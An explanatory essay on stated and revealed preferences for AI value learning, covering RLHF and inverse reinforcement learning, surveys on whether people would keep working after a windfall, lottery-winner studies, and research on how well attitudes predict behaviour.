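# Stated Preferences, Revealed Behaviour and Value Learning

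## What are stated and revealed preferences, and why does value learning need them?

Two common ways to find out what people want are to ask them and to watch what they do. A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants or would choose. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers about her wants from choices she has made. The two often disagree. A nurse might tell an interviewer that she would keep working even if she no longer needed the money, answering the kind of question that a 1976 study asked about work. She has never had enough money to test this. An AI system advising her on when to retire would have to decide whether to treat her answer as a forecast, a report on what makes her life go well, or a statement of principle. It would also have to allow that people sometimes tell interviewers what sounds respectable.

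*Value learning* tries to build AI systems that infer what people value from evidence of this sort, instead of receiving a fixed goal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for it in the paper behind MIRI's *New report* (2015), on the grounds that a machine acts as its programmers wrote it, and what they specify may not match well with what they intend. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, Daniel Dewey suggested the approach in 2011. The learner considers many possible sets of values and weighs each by its likelihood.

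### Preferences, attitudes and intentions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a *preference* is a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, as when a person prefers X to Y. An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a single thing, such as work. An *intention* is what a person says she plans or expects to do. The nurse can like her work, prefer it to staying at home, and still intend to stop at sixty because her knees hurt.

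In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to states of mind. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from some set that also contains Y. Most economists have not gone that far, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps explain why. A dinner guest named Erna can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her preferences seem contradictory if we look only at her choices, but not if we know that she dislikes taking the last piece of fruit. Choices also depend on beliefs. A student picks a degree for what she thinks it will lead to, and she may be wrong.

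Some preferences never show in behaviour because people have no chance to act on them. A person can prefer one lottery prize to another, but she cannot choose which one she wins. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes this as a general problem for value learning, which works mainly from behaviour, because people care about far more than their actions can demonstrate. The nurse is an example, since nobody has offered her a life in which the wage is irrelevant. The obvious remedy is to ask her, but philosophers disagree about whether her reply is just more behaviour, in verbal form, or a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind.

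Statements also leave out some of what people want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. She gets an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out had she thought of it.

### Forms of question

Researchers elicit stated preferences in several forms. The wordings below are invented, and all of them concern work.

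| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Rating | How important is your work to you, from 1 to 5? |
| Ranking | Put these in order of importance: work, family, leisure, religion. |
| Choice | If you no longer needed the money, would you continue to work or stop? |
| Willingness to pay | How much income a year would you give up to keep your job rather than stop? |
| Stated probability | What is the chance, in per cent, that you would still be working a year after a windfall? |
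| Free text | What would you miss if you stopped working? |

The form of the question limits what the answer can convey. A ranking shows the order of the options but not how strongly the respondent prefers one to another. A yes-or-no choice doesn't show how sure the respondent is, but a stated probability does. Willingness to pay puts everything on one scale, but the amount depends on how much money the respondent has. A *choice experiment* repeats the choice question with options that differ in several attributes (hours, pay, colleagues), so that the analyst can estimate the weight of each.

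Free text lets respondents raise things the researcher had not considered, but it captures only what comes to mind. In *PRISM*, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, respondents described in their own words the traits an AI system should consistently show. Their answers averaged 40 words, and the median respondent finished the survey of about twenty questions in 13 minutes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) therefore treats the answers as "top of mind" preferences and does not claim that they are complete or deeply considered.

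AI developers use several of the same forms when they ask people to judge a model's output. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how companies train language models, contrasts a five-point scale on which raters can call two answers about equal with an eight-point scale that has no midpoint, so raters must favour one answer. A rater with no view can choose the midpoint on the first scale, but her answer on the second will look like a mild preference.

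### Two routes from people to machines

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from conduct. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes (in chess, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and the program finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most. The inverse method takes the behaviour as given and searches for a reward that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with the models of repeated choice that econometricians developed separately, and show that the two fields have converged on similar mathematics. A person in situation *s* chooses among actions. Write Q(*s*, *a*) for the immediate reward of action *a* plus the discounted value of everything that follows. The models assume that she takes *a* with probability

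P(*a* | *s*) = exp Q(*s*, *a*) / Σ exp Q(*s*, *b*),

where the sum runs over all the actions *b* open to her. Better actions are likelier, and near-ties come out nearly even. The program tries candidate reward functions, works out the behaviour that each implies, and keeps one that fits the observed behaviour well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of drew on 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

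A program that recovers the reward behind people's behaviour, instead of just copying the behaviour, can apply that reward to circumstances nobody has yet observed. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom changed the rate by much, so past sales are a poor guide to the effect of a large cut. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and computed what the same people would do under a lower one. Predicting what the nurse would do after her windfall requires the same kind of inference. But many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Her attendance record could reflect a love of nursing, a need for the wage, or a dread of empty afternoons, and these explanations predict different choices once she no longer needs the wage.

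*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* starts from judgements. All the leading AI laboratories use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure, a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. From many such picks the developers train a *reward model*, often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. They then train the original model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began. The reward model rests on the assumption that

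P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. This is the earlier formula with only two options. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Only differences matter: adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so the scores put answers in order without settling whether any of them is good.

Liu and colleagues take an example from *PRISM* in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. That label could reflect a preference for accuracy, full sentences or caution, and the reward model needs many other comparisons to distinguish these. The nurse's attendance record poses a similar problem. Although the two routes are closely related, Lambert finds inverse reinforcement learning "oddly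 absent" from the practice of training on human feedback.

### A rater's comparison as a stated preference

Writers on AI disagree about whether a rater's choice between AI outputs is a stated or a revealed preference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) derives training on human feedback from revealed preference theory, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also refers to revealed preferences. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, treats ranking AI outputs as a use of stated preferences.

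The textbook's label fits better. Clicking on an answer is behaviour, but so is ticking a box on a questionnaire. A purchase reveals a preference because the buyer gets the thing and gives up the money. A paid rater is usually unaffected by either answer and reports a judgement about the two, in reply to a question somebody else wrote. Some cases fall in between. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers to their own question side by side, and a user who picks one may go on to rely on it, which makes the pick more like an ordinary choice.

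D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that training on human feedback is partly survey research, since it elicits, filters and aggregates judgements, and partly content moderation. Developers tell raters beforehand what counts as good behaviour, so a label may reflect the instructions as much as the rater's own view.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, also regard ratings as survey measurements, and they tested whether the wording of the question affects the answers. Their subjects compared two routes that a vehicle took across a grid, where it scored points for coins and for reaching a goal. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and its choices followed the points earned along the route somewhat more closely.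 A third question, about which path showed better decision-making, produced no significant shift. With nine people per wording and a small effect, the experiment cannot establish how much wording matters in general, but it gives one case where different groups, asked different questions about the same task and scoring rules, produced somewhat different labels.

A rating may not reflect a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think it is reasonable to assume that it does when raters understand the criterion alike, hold stable views, and answer through an interface that does not distort them. Comparisons between a plainly good and a plainly bad answer often meet these conditions, but it is less clear that questions about harm or political neutrality do. Working with two datasets, the researchers found that removing highly inconsistent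 raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The removed ratings may still have reflected preferences, because people can also waver over a question they care about.

### Behaviour, satisfaction and endorsement

Even if the nurse's answer is sincere and stable, it can be evidence of three different things: what she would do if she got the money (*behaviour*), what would turn out well for her by her own standards (*satisfaction*), and what she approves of on reflection (*endorsement*).

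Moral philosophers make related distinctions about welfare. Some identify a person's welfare with a mental state such as happiness, others with the fulfilment of her wishes. Because wishes can be misinformed or self-defeating, many in the second group count only the preferences she would have after deliberating thoroughly while calm and fully informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to determine what those preferences would be.

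If the nurse grew up in a family that despised idleness, her "I would keep working" is good evidence that she approves of a working life. It is much weaker evidence that she would still be working two years after a windfall, because she has never had to choose between night shifts and a house by the sea. It may be weaker still as evidence that staying would make her happy. Li mentions two reasons why satisfying a preference may not benefit the person who has it: the preference may rest on false information, or the person may have adapted it to constrained circumstances. For example, a nurse who has never been able to afford free time may have stopped wanting it.

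Statements can also predict behaviour better than they show values. A smoker who says he will have a cigarette after lunch gives an excellent forecast but almost no information about what he approves of. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and intentions, while revealed preferences tend to reflect the pressure of circumstances and trade-offs. But what a statement shows also depends on the question asked. Which information is needed also depends on how it will be used. A pension fund planning for retirements needs to know what the nurse will do, while an assistant she asks for advice on quitting her job needs to know how quitting would suit her.

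### How far one answer should move a belief

The *likelihood ratio* measures how good an answer is as evidence for a hypothesis about the person who gave it. It is the probability of the answer if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the answer by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the answer is not evidence for the hypothesis, however sincere it is.

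Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of people who value work for itself say they would continue, and that 50% of everyone else says so too, out of habit or politeness, or because they cannot picture the alternative. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so someone who began with even odds that the nurse values work for itself should move to 1.8 to 1, or about 64%. Had she said she would stop, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability would have fallen to about 17%. "Stop" is much the more informative answer in this population because so few people who value work for itself would give it. The survey's headline would also mislead, because 70% would say "continue" when only half the population values work for itself.

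The ratio depends on the hypothesis as well as the answer. The same answer can also be used to judge whether the nurse would still be in paid work a year after a windfall. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 75% of those who would stay say "continue", as do 65% of those who would leave. The ratio is then about 1.15, and the probability that she would stay rises only from 50% to 54%. Researchers can estimate these percentages by following people who come into money. They can't estimate the earlier pair this way, because no record shows who values work for itself. A value learner has to assume those figures or infer them from the person's other answers and her behaviour, which is the purpose of formal models of feedback.

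## What did the 1976 study ask about work, and what do people do after a windfall?

The 1976 study, Campbell, Converse and Rodgers's *The Quality of American Life*, came out of research at the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research. It examined how Americans judged their own lives, including what they needed and expected and how far they felt they were getting it. Interviewers visited 2,164 adults in the summer of 1971. According to the archive entry for the data, Campbell, Converse and Rodgers's *Quality of American Life, 1971* (1992), they asked about housing, marriage, health, friends, jobs, work histories and housework. Some questions had fixed answers, and others let people reply in their own words. The survey included measures of social desirability, the habit of giving answers that sound respectable, and interviewers noted how sincere each person seemed. The non-response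 rate was 20%, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*. In the spring of 1972 the team went back to 285 of the respondents.

Neither the archive entry nor the publisher's description of the 1976 book gives the exact wording of the question on continuing to work, or the percentage who said they would. Levitan and Johnson (1982) wrote in *Second Thoughts on Work* that studies had repeatedly found three in four workers would keep working after inheriting enough to live in comfort. That figure is not a safe substitute for the missing percentage, because they did not attribute it to the 1976 book and surveys on this subject differ by much more than sampling error can explain.

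### The question since 1955

Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss put a version of the question to 401 employed men and published the results in 1955. They wanted to know whether men in an industrial economy had come to see work as only a way to earn a living. *Function and meaning of work and the job* (Petaja, 1977), a master's thesis that repeated their analysis on newer data, gives the wording. Morse and Weiss asked each man to imagine that he had "inherited enough money to live comfortably without working" and say whether he thought he would work.

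About 80% of the men said they would go on working. Morse and Weiss asked these men why, and separated those who named something good about working from those who named something bad about not working. They also asked what the men would miss most if they stopped, and 31% mentioned the people they knew through work. More of the men wanted to go on working than wanted to stay in their present jobs. The share who would have continued fell from 90% among those aged 21 to 34 to 61% among those aged 55 to 64. It was 82% among men of 65 and over, perhaps because most of those who wanted to stop had already retired and so were no longer in the sample.

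Researchers disagree about whether the answers changed after 1955. Petaja compared the 1955 answers with those of full-time male workers in 1973 and found no statistically significant difference overall, although younger men had become less keen to work and men nearing retirement more keen. Vecchio (1980), in *The Function and Meaning of Work and the Job*, returned to the 1955 study and concluded that a larger proportion of people now worked only for the money. Scott Highhouse and two colleagues later extended the trend to 2006. According to the journalist Shankar Vedantam's summary of their work, quoted in Bakadesuyo's blog post *How many Americans would keep working after winning the lottery?* (2011), the share who would keep working fell from about 80% in 1955 to 72% around 1980, then declined gradually until 1994. The blog post gives the latest figure as 66%.

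The 1955 figure is an awkward baseline for this apparent slow loss of attachment to work. Vedantam describes Morse and Weiss's respondents as a representative sample of Americans, but the 401 in the analysis were all employed men. Women have often been less likely than men to say they would keep working. In a 2004 Gallup poll described in Lyons's *$10 Million Question*, 61% of male workers and 48% of female workers said they would. Adding women to a sample could therefore lower the percentage even if nobody had changed their mind.

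The longest consistent record comes from the General Social Survey, a national survey run from the University of Chicago. Since 1973, its respondents have had to imagine getting "enough money to live as comfortably as you would like" for the rest of their lives, and to say whether they would continue working or stop. The survey's page for this question, General Social Survey's *richwork*, lists unweighted counts for each year. In 1973, 566 people said they would continue and 253 said they would stop, so 69% of those who chose either answer would have continued. The same calculation gives 65% in 1974, 77% in 1980, 66% in 1994, 72% in 2018 and 65% in 2024. The apparent trend therefore depends on the starting year, since the share fell between 1980 and 2024 but was about the same in 1974 and 2024.

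The share changed most between 2018 and 2021, when it fell from 72% to 62%. A drop that large would very rarely occur by chance in samples of 1,000 and 1,600 people. But 2021 is the first year in which the counts include people who "skipped on web", so some respondents were answering online, and people may find it easier to admit that they would stop working when no interviewer is present. The 2021 survey also took place during the pandemic, which had changed many people's experience of work. Because the counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations, the lower figures since 2021 are weak evidence that Americans have come to care less about working.

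### How the wording and the arithmetic move the answer

In 1988 two surveys asked Americans the same question in the same words. In the General Social Survey, 71% of those who chose one of the two answers said they would continue working. In figures from Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics, the share was 57.8%, but that total includes the 8.7% of people who gave some other answer and the 3.1% who did not know. Leaving these people out, as the General Social Survey figure does, raises the share to 65.5% and closes most of the gap. Differences in whom the surveys interviewed might account for some of the remaining five or six points.

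The choice of denominator can also change how countries rank. In the institute's table, 52.4% of Dutch respondents would have continued working, which puts the Netherlands sixth out of seven, behind Italy, Britain and France. But nearly a quarter of the Dutch gave another answer, such as "it depends". Among those who chose to continue or to stop, 72% would have continued, which moves the Netherlands up to second, just behind Japan. Neither ranking is wrong, but people who said "it depends" are counted as not choosing work in the first and are left out of the second.

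Journalists and think tanks often report the percentage without saying whom it covers. Brookings' *Money alone doesn't buy happiness, work does* reports from the General Social Survey that 70% of Americans would continue to work. But the question goes only to people with a job, and since 1988 it has appeared on only some versions of the questionnaire. In 2018, 723 people said they would continue, which was 72% of those who chose an answer but only 31% of the whole sample of 2,348.

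Naming a sum of money changes the result too. Gallup asks employed Americans whether they would continue to work after winning $10 million in the lottery. In 2004, 55% said they would, compared with 70% on the General Social Survey's question, which mentions no sum. By 2013 the gap had closed. Gallup (2013) reported that two-thirds would continue, after three earlier polls in which between 39% and 44% had said they would stop. Its analysts suggested several reasons, including a new appreciation of work after the 2008 recession and the possibility that $10 million no longer seemed so much, given inflation, taxes and payment by instalments. A general change in attitudes to work should have affected the General Social Survey results as well, but they barely moved, at 70% in 2012 and 68% in 2014. The decline in what $10 million seemed to be worth therefore looks the likelier explanation, though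 neither sample was large.

The biggest difference comes from *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. It asked people in work what guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs voluntarily, with offers rising in steps from 60% to 120% of their current salary. At 100%, about 75% would leave. In the 2024 General Social Survey, only about a third of Americans said they would stop work if they had enough to live as comfortably as they liked. For many people that would be much more than their present salary, so more people seem willing to leave for the smaller sum.

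The terms of the two offers explain much of this. Suppose the nurse earns $70,000 a year. A prize worth $70,000 a year would give her a total of $140,000 if she kept her job and $70,000 if she stopped. Under Jacobs's offer, she receives the guaranteed income only if she leaves, so she has $70,000 either way and earns nothing extra by staying. It is striking that a quarter of workers would still stay. The offers also concerned a person's present job, and people who leave a job may go on working. Among the workers Jacobs classes as motivated mainly by status, 55% said they would go on to formal work of some kind, such as starting a business or finding another job.

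Answers to Gallup's follow-up question support the same conclusion. In 2004, 65% of those who would keep working after a $10 million win said they would stay in their current jobs. Those who would stay made up only 36% of all the workers polled.

| Survey | What the respondent imagines | Continue, % of all asked | Continue, % of those choosing either answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, 1988 | Enough money to live comfortably for life | 70 | 71 |
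| Institute of Statistical Mathematics, US, 1988 | The same | 58 | 66 |
| General Social Survey, 2004 | The same | 69 | 70 |
| Lyons, 2004 | Winning $10 million | 55 | 56 |
| General Social Survey, 2024 | The same as in 1988 | 64 | 65 |
| Jacobs, 2026 | Own salary guaranteed, on condition of leaving the job | about 25 | about 25 |

Other researchers have asked people whether they would stop or continue working if they had no economic reasons to carry on, without mentioning riches. In *Non-financial employment commitment* (1989), a study by Itzhak Harpaz of 8,763 workers in seven countries, the share who said they would continue ranged from 68.8% in Britain to 93.4% in Japan. The Japanese institute's figure for 1988, with the comfortable-for-life wording, was 64.1%. Part of the difference may come from the samples, since Harpaz surveyed only the labour force. The offer of lifelong comfort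 may also make people think of houses and travel in a way that having no economic reasons to work does not.

*A national study of non-financial employment commitment* (Warr, 1982) reports British answers to a question of the second kind. Among people in full-time jobs, 69% of men and 65% of women said they would continue working if they no longer needed the money, while only 15% of men and 18% of women wanted to stop and never start again. About one person in six fell into neither group, and a survey that offered only continuing or stopping would have hidden this by making them choose one.

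### What lottery winners did

Lottery winners come closest to facing the imagined situation for real, but the early studies of them are hard to reconcile. H. Roy Kaplan found in 1978 that nearly 80% of people who had won $1 million quit work. In a 1985 study of 576 winners, he found that only 11% had. Prize size explains part of the difference, since only about a quarter of the $50,000 winners in the first study resigned. But that is still more than twice 11%, so the two groups must have differed in other ways too, or the studies must have counted quitting differently.

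Arvey, Harpaz and Liao describe the most detailed of the surveys in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, which also gives the figures from Kaplan. They posted a questionnaire to 1,337 people who had won the Ohio or Iowa lotteries between 1985 and 1999. After removing people who had retired before they won and those who left answers blank, they had 117 winners. The prizes averaged $3.63 million in 1999 dollars and ranged from $23,000 to $31.8 million. Of the 117 winners, 100 (85.5%) had kept working, and those 100 had won $2.59 million on average. One respondent, a 64-year-old bus driver who won $20 million, wrote that the prize had not affected his work habits and would not.

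"Working" here includes several arrangements. About 63% of the winners stayed full-time with the same employer, 11% stayed with the same employer part-time, 10% started a business, and 6% stopped for a while before going back. Some winners ticked more than one answer, so these figures overlap. A far larger share of winners kept their old jobs than the 36% of workers in the 2004 Gallup poll who expected to, although the typical winner had much less than $10 million.

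Only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire sent it back, which is the study's main weakness. If half of the people who did not reply had stopped working, the true share still at work would be about 56%, but the survey would still have reported 85.5%. Arvey and colleagues looked for signs of this bias by comparing people who replied at once with those who replied after a second mailing, on the theory that late repliers resemble people who never reply. Only one of the 56 comparisons showed a significant difference, which was that late repliers were less satisfied with their jobs. The researchers point out that with so many tests, this could easily be chance. But satisfied winners were the most likely to keep working, so if the difference is real, the survey probably missed some people who quit.

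A better design compares people who won large lottery prizes with people who won small ones. People who buy tickets may differ from those who don't, and people who return questionnaires may differ from those who don't, but chance decides which ticket-holders win and how much. A researcher can therefore attribute the difference in their later work to the money. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote did this in 2001 with a postal survey of 802 players, of whom 42% replied. Arvey and colleagues report that, in this survey, people who won about $80,000 a year cut their working hours more than people who won about $15,000 a year.

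*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people who do not need to work, found that between 85% and 89% of prize winners kept working in several American and Swedish studies. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones, both in 2026 dollars. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time instead of quitting, and others reduced their hours.

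According to the review, winners also give up pay worth about 11% of their unearned income over their lifetimes in order to work less. On a prize of $400,000, that comes to $44,000. If the nurse earned $70,000 a year, this would cover about seven and a half months off, which she might take as a slightly shorter week for many years. The survey question has no option for working less, so she would correctly answer "continue", even though her hospital would have to find somebody to cover the missing shifts.

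Chan and colleagues take the number of winners who keep working as a sign of the non-financial value of work. This goes too far for the Swedish winners, because a prize of $400,000 will not support most people for life, and many of them still needed their wages. The larger American prizes are better evidence because those winners could more often have afforded to stop. But a wage is still worth having on top of a prize, and the review's 11% figure suggests that most people treat a windfall as extra income and leave their working lives mostly unchanged.

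Anecdotes about individual winners are weaker evidence still. Vecchio repeats a report that several London factory workers won enough on the football pools to live on for good, but went back to dull, repetitive jobs after a short holiday. A story like this gets told because it is surprising. Gallup cited the winners of a Powerball jackpot as proof that people act on the value they place on work. One of them, a 63-year-old woman from New Jersey, had told reporters that she would continue working while urging her husband to retire. She had the money by then, or was about to receive it, but she was still only stating an intention.

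### From a percentage to a person

These studies allow a rough test of whether answers to the work question predict what people do. Harpaz (2002), in *Expressing a wish to continue or stop working*, concluded that the question could be regarded as an accurate indicator of people's real intentions. About 90% of Israeli workers had told surveys that they would keep working without financial need. He cited two studies of winners for comparison. Only 11% of Kaplan's 576 winners had stopped working, and more than 86% of those in an early report of the study with Arvey had continued.

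However, all the winners he cites were American, so the match compares what Israelis said with what Americans did. In American surveys, about 70% of workers say they would keep working if they had enough to live on comfortably, and in 2004 only 55% said they would after receiving $10 million. In most studies of winners, 85% or more stayed in work. If people exaggerated their devotion to work to look respectable, the survey figures should be higher than the figures for winners. They are lower, probably because most prizes are smaller than the sum described in the question. Nearly 80% of Kaplan's million-dollar winners quit, far more than the survey answers would suggest. The answers therefore correctly indicate that most people keep working after an ordinary lottery win, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many.

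Even if the percentage of people who say they would keep working exactly matched the percentage who do so after a windfall, we would learn little about any one person. Suppose 70 of 100 workers say they would continue, all 100 then come into money, and exactly 70 continue. They could be the same 70 who said they would. They could also be the 30 who said they would stop and 40 of the others, in which case 30 people who said they would continue stopped. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to record people's answers before a lottery draw and then follow the winners.

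Arvey and colleagues could not do this, because they reached the winners only after their wins, in some cases twelve years later. They did measure how central work was to each winner's life, using statements such as "Life is worth living only when people get absorbed in work". Taken alone, this measure did not correlate significantly with quitting, but the size of the prize (0.40) and job satisfaction (−0.19) did. After controlling for age, education, occupation, satisfaction and the amount won, they found that people who put work at the centre of their lives were less likely to quit, and that the effect was strongest among those with the largest prizes. This makes sense, since a person with a small prize cannot afford to quit, however little work matters to her.

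But the attitudes may have followed the decision to quit or stay. People who quit after a win have a reason to decide that work was never very important to them, and people who stayed have a reason to think the opposite. The researchers reply that if winning had changed people's attitudes, those who won more should have rated work differently, and they did not. This is a fair test of whether money changes attitudes, but only 17 people in the sample had quit, so it is a poor test of whether quitting does. The satisfaction scores have a similar problem because people still working rated their current jobs, while those who had stopped rated jobs they remembered.

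About 66% of the winners rated the importance of work at 5 or more out of 7, compared with 81% of a larger American sample in 1982. The winners seem to have cared less about work than other Americans, yet most of them kept working. The comparison is loose because the surveys were nearly twenty years apart, but it is a reason not to infer how much people value work from how many of them keep working.

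Whether people say they would leave work is also a fairly weak sign of what they value in it. Jacobs sorted workers into four groups by what they rated as most important in a job, and a third of them fell into the "intrinsic" group, who care most about purpose, learning and contribution. Nearly one in four of this group refused every offer up to 120% of salary, compared with roughly one in six of the other workers, as calculated from the published counts. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, so learning that someone refused every offer raises the probability that she belongs to the intrinsic group from 33% to a little over 40%. More than half of those who refused every offer rated something else as most important: pay, status or the company of colleagues. These figures relate one set of survey answers to another, and predicting conduct should be harder.

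In *Psychological aspects of employment and unemployment* (1982), an editorial in a medical journal, the psychologist Peter Warr noted that most people say they would work even if they could afford not to. He inferred that the psychological benefits of employment appear to outweigh the drawbacks, which is a conclusion about what is good for people drawn from what they expect to do. It may well be true, but Morse and Weiss had already found men who wanted to keep working mainly to avoid something worse. Levitan and Johnson add that people tie their identity so closely to their work that questions about job satisfaction tend to provoke defensive answers.

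One way around this is to ask people how they feel while they are working. In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) followed 78 workers for a week, collecting reports from them at random moments during the day. They studied "flow", the state of being engaged in something challenging but within one's skills. The great majority of flow moments came during work rather than leisure. Nearly every measure of the quality of people's experience depended more on whether they were in flow than on whether they were at work or at leisure.

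Relaxation and motivation were the exceptions. Csíkszentmihályi and LeFevre found that people were more motivated in leisure than at work, whatever the quality of the experience. According to Shortform's summary of the research, *The Paradox Jobs Pose to Flow*, motivation meant whether people would rather have been doing something else. People were more likely to say they would when they were at work, even during flow, and were content to continue their leisure activities even without flow.

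The nurse could therefore have her best hours on the ward, spend some of them wishing she were at home, and still truthfully tell an interviewer that she would keep her job. Her reports of how her shifts feel are evidence of her satisfaction during those hours only. Her wish to be at home is a real preference, but a poor guide to whether she would resign, since most people who have that wish return to work the next day. When she says she would keep her job, she is weighing a whole way of life, including her colleagues, her routine and what she would do instead.

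## How well do attitudes and intentions predict behaviour?

The lottery studies compare what some people said with what other people did. Researchers have also questioned people about exercise, contraception, voting and many other subjects, then recorded what the same people did. In the early studies, attitudes predicted behaviour so poorly that some psychologists wanted to stop studying attitudes.

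### Why psychologists came to doubt self-reports

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common, but only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and other places they tried turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to them all to ask whether they would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 replies, 118 were refusals. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) treat his 1934 article as the first systematic study of whether attitudes match conduct.

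LaPiere's study is weak evidence that people act against their own attitudes, because whoever answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. The psychologist Donald Campbell pointed out that refusing an unnamed group by post is much easier than refusing two people at the desk. A mildly prejudiced innkeeper could write the letter and still give the couple a room without contradicting himself. In *Attitudes versus actions*, Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue that later writers have misread LaPiere. They think he was warning that a questionnaire may fail to measure a person's real attitude, by which he meant a tendency to act in a certain way.

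Other researchers did follow individuals. In 1937 Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes were almost uncorrelated with whether they cheated. (A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, while 1 means that one can be predicted exactly from the other.) At least 45 studies of attitudes and behaviour had appeared by the late 1960s. Wicker reviewed this work in 1969 and found correlations rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. He doubted that people had stable underlying attitudes at all.

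Many psychologists suspected that respondents were hiding views they thought disreputable, and so tried disguised questions and measures of sweat, heart rate and pupil size. Ajzen and colleagues report that the few researchers who checked found that plain questions predicted behaviour better than the disguised measures did. Some respondents no doubt altered their answers, but this does not explain why the correlations between attitudes and behaviour were so low.

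### Matching the question to the act

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, offered a better explanation. Most early researchers had measured a general attitude, such as an attitude to a minority group, and then observed one particular act, such as whether a student would sign a petition after seeing a black person sign it. Any act involves an action, a target, a context and a time, and a question that specifies the same four should predict the act well. Ajzen and Fishbein found strong correlations only where the question and the act shared at least the action and the target.

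Attitudes predict an act better when they are attitudes to that act rather than to something more general, as two older studies illustrate. In one, attitudes to the church were poor predictors of acts such as attending services and giving money, with a typical correlation of 0.19. In the other, attitudes to using birth control predicted contraceptive use at 0.68. Since the studies also differ in topic, better evidence comes from eight studies that varied only how closely the question matched the act. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, pooled these and found a correlation of 0.54 for attitudes to the act and 0.13 for general attitudes.

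General attitudes predict a person's overall behaviour better than they predict single acts. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen asked people which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. Attitudes to religion usually predicted any single behaviour poorly, but their correlations with the total number performed ranged from 0.61 to 0.71. A single act, such as giving money or organising the church picnic, depends on many things besides belief, including income and free time, and these other influences largely cancel out over a hundred acts.

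This may explain why the lottery winners' general attachment to work did not, on its own, clearly predict who quit. Quitting is a single act, and a fairer test of the attitude would add up many acts, such as taking extra shifts, training for new duties and coming back early from leave. If the nurse rates the importance of her work at 5 out of 5, an AI adviser has probably learned more about how she will generally behave at work than about what she would do in the month after a windfall.

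The survey question about continuing to work names an action but doesn't specify which job, what hours or for how long, and each respondent imagines her own comfortable life. The researchers who studied winners recorded whether people were still working, sometimes years later and after prizes of very different sizes. A question closer to what they recorded would ask the nurse whether, if she won $3 million tomorrow, she would still be working full-time at her hospital a year later.

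Even a well-matched question may be about something the respondent has never tried. In an experiment by Regan and Fazio, students rated how interesting they found five kinds of puzzle, then had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. The correlation between ratings and choices was a little over 0.5 among students who had already worked on examples, but about 0.2 among those who had only read descriptions and looked at solved examples. Most people who answer the work question have likewise never tried what they are asked about.

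### What a typical correlation means for one person

Kraus's full review covered 88 studies. Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005) covered 797 in *Which Behaviors Do Attitudes Predict?* and found that attitudes predict less well when an act seems difficult or when people feel social pressure to perform it. Glasman and Albarracín (2006) report the highest figure, in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*. They selected studies in which 4,598 people formed attitudes to something new to them, in circumstances that favoured prediction. Most were students in laboratories, about half of the experimental conditions used fairly trivial things such as puzzles, and researchers observed the behaviour within about two weeks, often immediately. The most recent review, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), combines six earlier meta-analyses and also covers intentions.

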